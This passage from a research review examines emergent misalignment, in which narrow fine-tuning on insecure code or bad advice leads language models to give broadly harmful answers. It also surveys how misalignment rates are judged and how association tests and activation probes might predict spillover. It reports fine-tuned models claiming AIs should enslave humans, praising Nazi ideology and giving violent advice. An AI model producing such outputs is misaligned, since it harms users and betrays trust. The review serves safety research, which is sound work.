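# Measuring value associations inside language models to predict when narrow training changes broad values

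## How narrow training can change broad values, and what measurement might reveal

A large language model first learns to predict text from a large body of writing, and its developers then train it further to act as an assistant. Companies and researchers often fine-tune the resulting model, which means training it again on a smaller and usually narrower set of examples. A law firm might fine-tune a model on contracts, and a software company might use its own code. Both would expect the model to improve at the new task and otherwise behave as before. Sometimes, however, its behaviour also changes outside the domain of the fine-tuning data. These changes can extend to the model's values and character, which show in the advice it gives, how it talks about people and whether it tells the truth.

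The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow flawed task makes a model give harmful or malicious answers to unrelated questions. One explanation is that the model's internal representation of the task already lies close to its representation of good and bad conduct, so training on the task shifts both. If so, researchers could measure this closeness before training to predict which training sets are risky.

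### The insecure-code experiment

The phenomenon became known through a February 2025 preprint, and *Nature* published an extended account in January 2026. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each task, a user asks for help with a program without mentioning security, and the answer is code that contains a security vulnerability, with no comment or warning. On new coding tasks, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, while the original model rarely did.

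The team then gave the model eight open-ended prompts unrelated to programming, including a question about what it would do as ruler of the world and a message from a user who has had enough of their husband. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. In some answers it asserted that AIs should enslave humans, and in others it praised Nazi ideology or gave violent or illegal advice. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. Models fine-tuned on secure code, or on the same insecure code after a user had asked for it for a purpose such as teaching, showed nothing similar.

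The effect of insecure code depends heavily on the model. Betley and colleagues saw almost no effect in GPT-4o-mini and very little in GPT-3.5, but they did find it in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model specialised in code. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that within the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, insecure code has this effect only in the coding variants. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports an average rate of 0.00 on the same eight questions for eight open models fine-tuned on insecure code. Other training sets, such as bad medical or financial advice, produce the effect more readily in open models, which is why much of the later research uses these datasets.

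### What the misalignment rate measures

All these percentages are misalignment rates, meaning the share of a model's sampled answers that a judge model rates as both coherent and misaligned. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* describes the usual procedure. GPT-4o reads each question and answer, then scores the answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and, under separate instructions, for coherence. The procedure discards answers that score below 50 for coherence and counts the rest as misaligned if they score below 30 for alignment. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explains that the coherence rule is meant to keep gibberish from counting as harm.

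The score is an average of the scores the judge might give, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the judge gives a 60% probability to a score of 20 and 40% to a score of 50. The average is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 50 = 32, which is too high for the answer to be labeled "misaligned", although the judge's most likely score, 20, would be low enough.

Details like this one can substantially change the measured rate of misalignment. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) rescored identical answers under different judges and rules. One model's rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Another model, fine-tuned on bad legal advice, went from 27% to 42% when a score of exactly 30 counted as misaligned. Weighted averaging removed this sensitivity to the cutoff, but changing the judge still shifted the results. The rate also depends on the denominator.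 In one of their experiments, 54 of 918 coherent answers were misaligned, a rate of 5.88%, but dividing by all 1,200 answers sampled would give 4.5%.

Gupta and colleagues object that many studies rely on about 50 questions, and some on fewer than ten. A referee had made the same complaint about Betley and colleagues' study in *Nature*'s published *Peer Review File*, pointing out how far the rates fell on a further 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance. Betley and colleagues answered that the effect's existence mattered more than its exact size. That is a fair defence of a discovery, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to predict the size. Larger question sets can still give coarse measurements. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses 72 questions with one answer to each, so a single bad answer moves the rate by 1.4 percentage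 points.

Some answers are also wrongly counted as spillover. The standard eight questions include one about making a quick buck, and a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice will plausibly answer it with risky financial advice. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* therefore adds a classifier that discards answers inside the training domain. Harmless training data can also raise the rate. Gupta and colleagues got the 5.88% above by fine-tuning the open model Llama-3.1-8B on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 4.52% by fine-tuning it on factual answers with a scatological theme. If a model trained on flawed data shows a rate of 5%, the flaw may therefore have contributed little to it.

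Even a reliable rate would combine many behaviours into one number. Domingues and colleagues scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), across 104 combinations of model and training set. The eight-question rate tracked the overall size of the change well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but was much worse at showing which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst attainable). Training on insecure code raised discrimination by 0.18, even though its average rate was 0.00.

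Betley, Tan and colleagues noted in their 2025 conference slides for *Emergent Misalignment* that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct became less coherent than GPT-4o as it became misaligned. If incoherent answers are discarded, the misalignment rate for such a model is based on a smaller and perhaps unrepresentative part of what it writes.

How well judges agree with people is less settled than their wide use suggests. In the *Peer Review File*, Betley and colleagues say that their own reading of the answers broadly agreed with the judge's, but they give no figure. Domingues and colleagues checked their judges against a single human annotator. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.87 between the judge and human raters on 320 answers, with the raters unaware of the experimental condition (kappa corrects agreement for chance, and 1 is perfect). The judge caught 85% of the answers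 that humans called misaligned and wrongly flagged about 1% of the rest, so the misalignment rates it produces are probably too low. However, that judge was Claude Opus 4.8, and the misalignment came from text in the prompt, not fine-tuning, so the figure does not carry over directly to GPT-4o and the insecure-code models. High agreement also does not guarantee a sound test. Gupta and colleagues audited a deception benchmark with a reported 97.1% human agreement and found that 18% of its scenarios left out a fact the model needed in at least one version of the prompt.

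### Activations, directions and the angles between them

A misalignment rate describes what a model writes. The proposed explanation concerns what happens inside it, and needs a few ideas from geometry.

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation, which is the model's internal representation of the text at that point. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each activation holds 4,096 numbers. One can treat an activation as a point in 4,096-dimensional space, or as an arrow from the origin to that point.

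A direction is a vector in this space along which some property varies. To find one for moral goodness, a researcher might run the model on many descriptions of kind acts and many of cruel acts, average the activations for each group, and subtract the cruel average from the kind one. The resulting vector points from cruelty towards kindness. It may also point from gloomy words towards cheerful ones if the two sets of descriptions differ in that way, and this ambiguity causes much of the difficulty in the field.

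Projection is how far an activation lies along a direction. For an activation a and a direction v of length 1, it is the dot product, which multiplies the matching numbers in a and v and adds the results.

a · v = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

With only two dimensions, the activation (3, 4) has a projection of 3 on the direction (1, 0). Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way and ignores their lengths:

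cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The activation (3, 4) has length 5, so its cosine with (1, 0) is 3/5, or 0.6. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle, and -1 opposite directions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly always close to a right angle, with a typical cosine of about 0.016, positive or negative. By that standard, 0.3 is large. But activations from a real model are not random, and two directions may both partly reflect an irrelevant property such as sentence length. A fairer comparison is with directions for properties that should have no connection with morality.

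Researchers can also intervene on activations while the model runs. In steering, they add a multiple of a direction to the activations and see how the model's behaviour changes. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, write this as h′ = h + αv, where h is the activation, v the direction and α the strength. In ablation, researchers remove a direction to see what depended on it. Fine-tuning instead changes the model's weights, and so changes the activations the model computes for the same text. Training moves a model along a direction if it increases the average projection of the model's activations onto that direction, measured on a fixed set of texts.

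### Four claims in one hypothesis

Betley and colleagues suggest that the same internal features may drive many kinds of harmful behaviour, so training a model in one of these behaviours, such as writing insecure code, brings out the others. Using this idea for prediction requires splitting it into four claims, because a study can support any one of them without testing the rest.

One claim is that the value association exists before narrow training. A value association is a measurable link in a model's representations between a feature that is not itself moral, such as a flaw in code, and a moral, evaluative or persona direction, where a persona direction corresponds to a type of character such as a villain. Testing the claim requires finding two directions in the original model, one that separates insecure from secure code and a moral direction derived from other texts. The cosine similarity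 between them must persist when the examples are matched for topic, length and tone. Finding a direction for villainy is not enough, because insecure code might not be associated with it. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment in a base model, which has had no assistant training, and this suggests that the link need not come from that later stage. But they had to embed their questions in a programming task, and they warn that the trained behaviour is hard to distinguish from spillover in that setting.

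The claim that training on the task moves the model along the associated direction needs its own test. This test compares activations on the same texts before and after fine-tuning. It also needs a control, because any fine-tuning shifts activations in some direction. Vetter and colleagues compare a model fine-tuned on subtly harmful advice with one fine-tuned on sound advice in the same field, so that shifts caused by the subject alone cancel out.

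Another part of the hypothesis is that this movement causes the broad change in behaviour, which correlation alone cannot establish. Gupta and colleagues distinguish evidence about what a model does, what its behaviour leads to, and why the behaviour occurs, and they ask for interventions before anyone makes a claim about why. If the hypothesis is right, steering the original model along the direction should produce harmful answers on many unrelated subjects, and ablating the direction in the fine-tuned model should reduce them. Random directions of the same length should do neither, and the model should stay coherent and competent throughout. These effects are worth testing separately from the movement itself because Vetter and colleagues found that how far a feature moved in fine-tuning did not predict how well it worked for steering.

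The last claim is that researchers can measure the association early enough to predict the change. They could do this before any training, using only the original model and the training set. To test this, they would record forecasts for many training sets before anyone trains on them, then compare the forecasts with the spillover that follows. The forecasts should also beat simpler methods, such as asking another model to read the data and guess. A weaker version of the claim requires only a warning during training. Betley and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct every ten steps and tracked the probability it gave to misaligned answers. Models trained on secure and on insecure code began to diverge on this measure after about 40 steps. They had already diverged in how they wrote code, so the model has begun to learn the flaw by the time this warning appears.

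### A toy calculation

Suppose that t is a task direction, pointing from secure towards insecure code, and m a moral direction, pointing from good towards harmful conduct. Both have length 1, and their cosine is 0.3. Training shifts the model's activations by a distance of 2 along t. The movement along m is then

(2t) · m = 2 × 0.3 = 0.6

In two dimensions, with m = (1, 0) and t = (0.3, 0.954), the shift is (0.6, 1.908). Most of the shift is perpendicular to the moral direction, but the model has still moved 0.6 towards harmful conduct, even though nothing in the training set was about morality. If the cosine between m and t were 0, the same training would not have changed the moral projection.

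The calculation assumes that training moves the model only along the task direction. In practice the full shift would be 2t + r, where r is everything else the model learns from the data, and the movement along m becomes 0.6 + r · m. There is no spillover if r · m is -0.6. If r · m is 1, the total is 1.6, and the cosine accounts for less than half of it. A cosine measured before training contains no information about r, and it doesn't give the distance of 2, which depends on the amount of data, the learning rate and the number of training steps.

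The other assumption is linearity, which requires two things. The shift has to be the same for every text, so that what the model learns on coding requests also applies when someone asks for advice about a marriage. Behaviour also has to change in proportion to the projection. A real model might answer normally at a projection of 0.6 and change abruptly at 0.8, in which case an accurate measurement of the geometry could still give the wrong misalignment rate.

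## Word association tests and whether their scores match behaviour

Researchers measured associations between concepts and values long before anyone fine-tuned a chat model. The oldest method comes from psychology and has the longest record of comparisons between association scores and what a system then does. That record helps show how far to trust such scores.

### From reaction times to word vectors

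The psychologist Anthony Greenwald and colleagues published the Implicit Association Test (IAT) in 1998 to measure associations that people might hide or not know they have. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (Wang, Xue and Greenwald, 2019) describes the procedure with flowers and insects. A person sorts items on a screen using two keys, one for each hand. In one round, the left key is for flowers and pleasant words, and the right key is for insects and unpleasant words. In another round, insects share a key with pleasant words, and flowers share one with unpleasant words. If the person responds faster when flowers and pleasant words share a key, the result counts as an implicit preference for flowers.

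Psychologists disagree about what the reaction times measure. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, contrast two readings. The older reading is that the test uncovers personal attitudes that people are unwilling or unable to express. The newer one is that it reflects which things people have absorbed as occurring together in their surroundings, whatever they believe. The newer reading fits language models more naturally, since they also learn from what occurs together.

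Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted the IAT to word embeddings. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, which an algorithm computes from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. They replaced reaction time with cosine similarity and called the result the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). Using embeddings trained on web text, they reproduced a range of IAT findings. Some were harmless, such as the preference for flowers over insects, and others concerned race and gender.

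WEAT needs two sets of target words, X and Y, of equal size, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. In the flower test, each set has 25 words. X contains flowers, Y insects, A pleasant words such as "peace", and B unpleasant words such as "filth". The association score of a single word w is

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

A positive score means that w lies closer to the pleasant words. The effect size compares the two target sets:

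d = [mean of s over X − mean of s over Y] / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

The permutation test then checks whether chance could produce such a difference. Its statistic is the sum of the scores in X minus the sum of the scores in Y. The test pools the target words, splits them into two equal groups in every possible way, and recomputes the statistic for each split. The p-value is the share of splits that give a larger value than the original grouping.

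### A worked example

This example uses invented two-dimensional vectors for two flowers, two insects and four attribute words. Every vector has length 1, so the cosine between any two is their dot product. For "rose" and "peace", it is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1.

| Target word | love (1, 0) | peace (0.8, 0.6) | filth (0, 1) | poison (−0.6, 0.8) | Pleasant mean | Unpleasant mean | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
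| tulip (1, 0) | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 1.2 |
| rose (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| wasp (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| flea (0, 1) | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.6 |

The flowers have a mean score of (1.2 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.9, and the insects have a mean of (0.24 − 0.6) / 2 = −0.18. The difference is 1.08.

The standard deviation comes next. The mean of all four scores is 0.36, and the scores differ from it by 0.84, 0.24, −0.12 and −0.96. The squares of these differences add up to 1.699. Dividing by 4 gives 0.425, and the square root is 0.652. So

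d = 1.08 / 0.652 = 1.66

This is close to the maximum value of d, which is 2. The limit exists because the standard deviation is calculated across both target sets together, so it grows as the sets move apart.

For the permutation test, the real statistic is (1.2 + 0.6) − (0.24 − 0.6) = 2.16. There are six ways to choose which two of the four words count as X, and they give statistics of 2.16, 1.44, 0.24, −0.24, −1.44 and −2.16. None exceeds the real one, so the formula gives p = 0. A cautious analyst would count the real split as one of the six and report 1/6, or about 0.17. Four words are too few to rule out chance. With eight words in each set, there are 12,870 splits, and p can fall below 0.0001.

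In the example, the wasp is slightly closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones, so a large d means only that insects score lower than flowers, not that both insects are "unpleasant" in the embedding. This matters for spillover because a model might represent insecure code as less good than secure code while placing both on the good side. *ML-EAT* (2024) is a multilevel version of the test, designed to give more detail than a single effect size and p-value.

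### Sentences and contexts

A word embedding gives "club" one vector, whether it means a weapon or a society. Modern language models compute a new activation for each occurrence of a word, so a tester has to choose the surrounding text. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which inserts each word into plain templates such as "This is [word]" and applies the WEAT formulas to the vectors of whole sentences.

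The flower effect was 1.56 for a simple average of word vectors but 0.62 for BERT, a model Google released in 2018 to represent text rather than write it. For men's and women's names paired with career and family, the effect fell from 1.74 to 0.08. May and colleagues warn against concluding that BERT was less biased, because some of the results made little sense. One test pairs mathematics and the arts with male and female words, and another does the same for science and the arts. The two tests should give similar results, but the p-values were 0.00001 and 0.14 in BERT, and 0.89 and 0.0001 in OpenAI's first GPT model.

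They offer several possible reasons: the words in a set may not form a single concept for the model, the templates may be less neutral than they look, or cosine similarity may be a poor measure for such models. Whichever is right, SEAT can detect an association but cannot show that one is absent. This limits its use as a safety check, since a low score for a training set would not show that the set is safe.

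An alternative method keeps the template but uses the vector of the word itself instead of the whole sentence. *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) compared several models on tests of intersectional bias (race and gender in combination). Two versions of BERT showed significant positive effects on 71% and 38% of these tests, and two sizes of GPT-2 did on 29% and 10%. Such large gaps between closely related models suggest that a tester would have to measure the exact model that someone plans to fine-tune.

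The Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT), which Guo and Caliskan introduced in 2021, replaces templates with real sentences from Reddit. It picks one occurrence of each word at random, computes d, and repeats the process with new occurrences. The default is 10,000 rounds, according to *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022). The rounds are then combined in a weighted average:

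combined effect = (v₁d₁ + v₂d₂ + … + vₙdₙ) / (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)

*How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) explains that each round's weight v is 1 divided by the sum of the variance within the round and the variance between rounds, so noisy rounds count for less. *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (2024) reports combined effects of 0.65 for flowers and insects, 0.54 for musical instruments and weapons, and 0.49 for European American and African American names.

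CEAT makes the choice of context less arbitrary, but its average doesn't show how much an association varies between contexts. A combined effect of 0.5 could come from an association of that strength in every sentence, or from a strong association in half the sentences and none in the rest. If a task feature has moral associations only in some contexts, the average is little help in predicting whether training will activate them.

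### A moral direction in BERT

WEAT's standard attribute lists concern pleasantness, not morality. The unpleasant list has "murder" and "abuse" alongside "cancer", "poverty" and "vomit". In *BERT has a Moral Compass*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2019) tried to measure right and wrong more directly, using a version of BERT designed for comparing sentences.

Their method, which builds on earlier work by Jentzsch and colleagues, turns an action into a question such as "Should I kill people?" It then compares the question q with a positive answer a and a negative answer b:

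bias(q, a, b) = cos(a, q) − cos(b, q)

The score is negative if the question is closer to "No, you should not" than to "Yes, you should". The final score is the average across ten phrasings of the question.

Schramowski and colleagues tested the method on 100 verbs, 50 with strongly positive associations in a word embedding and 50 with strongly negative ones. The question scores correlated with the WEAT scores at 0.88 for BERT and 0.73 for an older sentence model. These correlations support the method less than they might seem to, because both scores come from embeddings of human text and neither is an independent measure of morality. Choosing verbs only from the two ends of the WEAT scale also made a high correlation easier to obtain. The verbs also show how far pleasantness had stood in for morality. The good actions included "brunch" and "picnic", and the bad ones included "rot", "suppurate"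 and "exculpate", which means to clear someone of blame.

The team then looked for a single moral direction. They phrased about 65 actions as questions, embedded the questions, and ran principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. In BERT, one direction accounted for far more of the variation than any other. Verbs such as "murder" and "torture" lay towards one end, and "welcome" and "thank" towards the other.

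The direction captured some context, placing killing people at the bad end and killing time on the good side. But killing time also scored better than helping old people or being moral, and travelling to Germany scored as something one should not do. Such errors would be expected if the direction mixed moral approval with other properties, including pleasantness. Principal component analysis cannot separate these properties, because it finds whatever varies most, and the researcher must then decide what to call it. Later work more often finds directions by contrasting two sets of texts.

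*BERT has a Moral Compass* gave an early sign that a text model's representations contain something like a moral scale. It could not show that the scale affects behaviour, because the model only turned sentences into vectors and gave no advice.

### How well embedding scores track behaviour

By 2020 many researchers were using WEAT to judge whether a system was biased, but few had checked that the score predicted biased behaviour. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested this on hundreds of trained models. They computed the WEAT score of a set of word embeddings, then trained a system that used the embeddings for a practical task. The task was either hate speech detection, in English or Spanish, or coreference resolution, which means working out whom a word such as "she" refers to. They measured how much the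 system's errors differed between groups, then made the embeddings more or less biased and repeated the process.

WEAT was not a good predictor, because its scores rose and fell with the behavioural measure in only a few conditions. The clearest was coreference with word2vec, a common type of embedding, where the correlation was positive and moderate. The correlation disappeared with fastText, another type of embedding.

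Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues changed the bias in word embeddings either by moving the finished word vectors directly or by changing the balance of the training text. In English hate speech detection, the bias score correlated with one kind of error positively under the first method and negatively under the second. The same change in the score therefore went with opposite changes in behaviour, depending on the method. Fine-tuning changes a model's representations in yet another way, so even a well-tested score might relate differently to behaviour after it.

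WEAT's known technical faults may explain part of the failure. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues mention that WEAT is sensitive to word frequency and to the choice of words. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) reports that Ethayarajh and colleagues proved in 2019 that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

A mismatch between the two measurements may explain more of the weak correlation. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison with WEAT word lists taken from the tests of behaviour. The correlation became moderate to high for coreference but stayed near zero for hate speech. Even in coreference, a WEAT score of 0 did not guarantee fair behaviour, because embeddings with that score still left a performance gap of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

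*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an earlier study's finding that a measure of bias in a model's representations correlated strongly with biased behaviour. The earlier study had used the same dataset for both measurements. When *Choose Your Lenses* measured the representations on a different dataset, the score explained only 2.5% of the variation in behaviour. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) fine-tuned five language models on a set of biographies and found that some association scores, including a variant of WEAT, correlated strongly with bias after training. Other scores correlated less well, and five models are too few to show which correlations would hold elsewhere.

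*Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) is the study closest to the question of spillover. It tested the bias transfer hypothesis, the theory that biases from a model's initial training turn into harmful behaviour after fine-tuning. On two classification tasks, reducing the bias in the model's representations before fine-tuning did little to reduce discrimination afterwards. But simple changes to which words occurred together in the fine-tuning data had no effect on a pre-trained model, so what the model had already learned still influenced the outcome in ways the bias score did not capture.

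These results are evidence against using an association score alone to predict what fine-tuning will do. They do not refute the explanation of emergent misalignment, which involves a different kind of training. Steed and colleagues tested whether an existing bias survives training on an ordinary task. In emergent misalignment, the training data itself pushes the model towards a flaw, and an association that had no effect on the original model's behaviour might begin to affect how the trained model behaves.

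### Reading associations from output probabilities

The probabilities that a language model assigns to every possible next word offer another way to measure association. *Mind Your Bias* (2022) describes an early version, which compares the probabilities a model gives to words that could fill a gap in a sentence. Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026) argue in *RPAM* that such scores did poorly because they used absolute probabilities. Their Relative Probability Association Metric compares each attribute word's probability with those of the other attribute words in the test.

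To measure a target t, they put it into a short prompt stating that certain words are associated, and record the model's raw prediction score z for each attribute word as the next word. They convert the scores with the softmax function:

p(vᵢ, t) = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

The sum covers only the n attribute words in the test, so their values of p add up to 1.

An invented example shows why this helps. A model gives "love" a probability of 0.004 and "filth" 0.001 after "rose", and 0.0004 and 0.0001 after "marigold". The absolute difference is ten times as large for "rose", but only because the model is ten times as likely to continue with either word. Normalisation gives both flowers 0.8 for "love" and 0.2 for "filth". Hodel and colleagues turn RPAM into a version of WEAT by replacing the cosine with p in the formulas for s and d.

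On real data, normalisation greatly increased the correlation between RPAM and human ratings of how pleasant words are. For GPT-2 with one prompt, the correlation was 0.85 with normalisation and 0.02 without it. With a second prompt, it was 0.79 with normalisation and −0.37 without it.

Hodel and colleagues ran three experiments on GPT-2, Mistral-7B and the chat model Mistral-7B-Instruct. In the first experiment, RPAM reproduced all ten classic WEAT associations in all three models, including some that earlier methods had missed in GPT-2. However, all ten tests were expected to find an association, so these results do not show that the score stays near 0 when there is none.

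The second experiment compared RPAM with human judgements of individual words and sentences. Across the three models, its scores for 399 words correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at 0.67 to 0.71. It also classified film-review sentences as positive or negative with an F1 score of 0.71 to 0.73, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. F1 combines the share of positive sentences that a method identifies with the share of its positive labels that are correct.

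The third experiment compared RPAM scores with what the models wrote. Hodel and colleagues prompted Mistral-7B-Instruct to rate the same 399 words from 1 to 5, and its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.73 with RPAM scores from the same model. For film reviews, RPAM matched Mistral-7B's own classifications with an F1 of 0.74, and those of a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on film reviews with an F1 of 0.92.

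A correlation of 0.73 is much better than the older record, but the human ratings predicted Mistral-7B-Instruct's ratings better, with a correlation of 0.89. Those human ratings were published in 1986, so looking a word up in the published list would have predicted the model's rating better than measuring the model's probabilities. On film reviews, human labels also did better than RPAM for Mistral-7B (0.93 against 0.74) and equally well for GPT-2. RPAM would be most useful where a model's associations differ from people's, but these experiments provide little evidence about such cases.

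The choice of prompt also affects the score. Hodel and colleagues developed their two prompts on GPT-2 using some of the data they later report results on, which may inflate GPT-2's results. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, changing the prompt lowered the correlation with human word ratings from 0.71 to 0.56.

Other limits matter for fine-tuning. The first two experiments used the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and the Mistral models have 7 billion parameters. All are small and old by 2026 standards. Most of the tests measure pleasantness, and all are in English. The third experiment used the same words and sentences to measure association and behaviour, and *Choose Your Lenses* found that correlations can mislead under that condition. RPAM also uses word probabilities rather than the activations behind them. This makes it more like a rating task, where the answer is itself a likely next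 word, but a less direct test of the hypothesis about directions inside the model. Each comparison used one model at one point in time, so none tested whether a score taken before fine-tuning predicts behaviour after it.

### Word choices by chat models

Developers of commercial models often withhold activations and next-word probabilities, but testers can still prompt the models to associate words. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, point out that the studies finding a poor match with behaviour had looked inside models. They see tests based on a model's written answers as a promising alternative. Lin and Li (2025), in *Implicit Bias in LLMs*, describe several forms of these tests, such as analogies with missing words and sentences in which "she" could refer to either of two people.

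The best-known form is the LLM Word Association Test, which Bai and colleagues published in 2025. The prompt contains a shuffled list of words, such as words about careers and families, and the model has to write "Ben" or "Julia" after each. Apsel and Jones explain that the score is the share of career words paired with the man's name, plus the share of family words paired with the woman's, minus 1. For example, shares of 5/7 and 3/7 give a score of 5/7 + 3/7 − 1, or about 0.14. Scores range from −1 for fully reversed answers to 1 for fully stereotyped ones. Bai and colleagues found consistent bias on 15 of the 21 stereotypes they tested, in models that showed little bias when asked directly.

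Apsel and Jones gave the 15 tests to four model families, with and without reasoning (intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer). The average scores were as follows.

| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The reductions for the GPT and Claude models were large and statistically significant, while the small changes for Gemini and Llama could be due to chance. The GPT comparison is weaker than the others because GPT-4.1 and o3 are different models. For Claude, the same model produced both scores, yet the measured bias fell by more than two thirds. The score therefore depends partly on how the model arrives at its answer, not only on what its weights store.

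A second experiment used words with no social meaning. "Cause" and "restore" are neutral, but "cause" often appears near words such as "damage", and "restore" near words such as "peace". The models tended to pair "cause" with negative words and "restore" with positive ones, and reasoning did not significantly change this. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning may bring in values from the models' later training, which discourages social stereotypes but does not address the word "cause". Most task features are more like "cause" than like a social group, so a neutral-looking feature of code or prose could keep its associations whether or not the model reasons.

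*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested whether word choices predict decisions in eight recent models, using Chilean surnames that suggest high social status. For the association score, each model was given only a surname and had to divide 100 probability points among levels of university prestige or types of school. For the decisions, each model scored applicants for study, jobs, fellowships and legal aid. The applicants' records were identical except for the name.

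The associations were often strong. Gemini 3.6 Flash's probability of choosing high status was 62 points higher for elite surnames than for common ones, and the difference was significant in seven of the eight models. Elite surnames are also unusual, so Abdullah X added a set of rare surnames with no status label. The elite surnames scored higher than these in all eight models, so rarity alone could not explain the result.

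Elite surnames barely changed the models' decisions. In five models, including Gemini, the effect was within 0.10 standard deviations of zero, a margin fixed in advance. The correlation between association and decision across models was 0.20, but this estimate is very uncertain. With only eight models, a conventional 95% interval runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.8. A correlation is also hard to detect when most of the decision effects are close to zero. The individual cases are more persuasive than this correlation. Gemini had the strongest association but almost no effect on decisions, so a strong association is not enough to change behaviour.

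This matters for fine-tuning because a model might strongly associate insecure code with bad character and still write ordinary, helpful answers, as most assistants do before fine-tuning. An association score would be useful if it could identify which associations training is likely to turn into behaviour, but none of these studies tested whether it can.

### What a test of training tasks would need

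Nobody in this literature has designed an association test for the features of a fine-tuning task. The following design uses insecure code to illustrate what one might require.

The target sets would be contrasting examples of the task, such as 25 insecure and 25 secure programs that solve the same problems. They should be actual examples, because the similarity between short written descriptions of two values only weakly predicts how training on one changes the other. Since the programs come in pairs, the permutation test should swap labels only within each pair. Twenty-five pairs allow about 33.6 million arrangements, which is more than enough to detect a small difference.

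One pair of attribute sets would describe wrong and right conduct, such as cheating a customer and dealing with one honestly. Another would describe kinds of people, such as a saboteur and a conscientious engineer. A third would contain bad and good things that nobody is responsible for, such as illness and sunshine. If insecure code is as close to illness as to cheating, the test has measured a link with badness in general, which was also the problem with the verbs in *BERT has a Moral Compass*.

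The programs in each pair should match in length, layout and comments. Rarity needs its own control, as in Abdullah X's study, so a tester could add a set of secure but unusual programs. Suppose insecure programs score 0.30 closer to wrong conduct than ordinary secure ones do, and unusual secure programs score 0.22 closer. Only 0.08 of the difference could then be attributed to the security flaw.

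Finally, the test needs cases where the score should be low. One is insecure code that a user requests for teaching, since training on it did not cause broad misalignment in Betley and colleagues' experiments. The tester would score the same programs with and without that request in the prompt. If the two scores were the same, the test would have failed to detect the difference that determined whether misalignment spread.

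## Probes for moral and persona directions

A probe condenses many labelled texts into a single direction, whereas word association tests compare words or texts one at a time. Researchers can compare this direction with others, add it to a model's activations or remove it from them. This comes closer to testing the proposed explanation of spillover, but the result depends on which texts they choose and how they turn those texts into a direction.

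### Two ways to find a direction

The usual methods start with two labeled sets of texts, such as descriptions of wrong and right conduct, whereas sparse autoencoders look for features without labels. A researcher records the model's activations on each text at one layer, using either the last token's activation or an average over several tokens.

The difference of means needs no training. If μ⁺ is the mean activation for wrong conduct and μ⁻ the mean for right conduct, the direction is

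θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The projection θ · x then scores any new activation x.

The other method, logistic regression, trains a linear classifier. It looks for a vector w and a number b such that

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

is close to 1 for wrong conduct and close to 0 for right conduct. With y = 1 for wrong and y = 0 for right, training minimises

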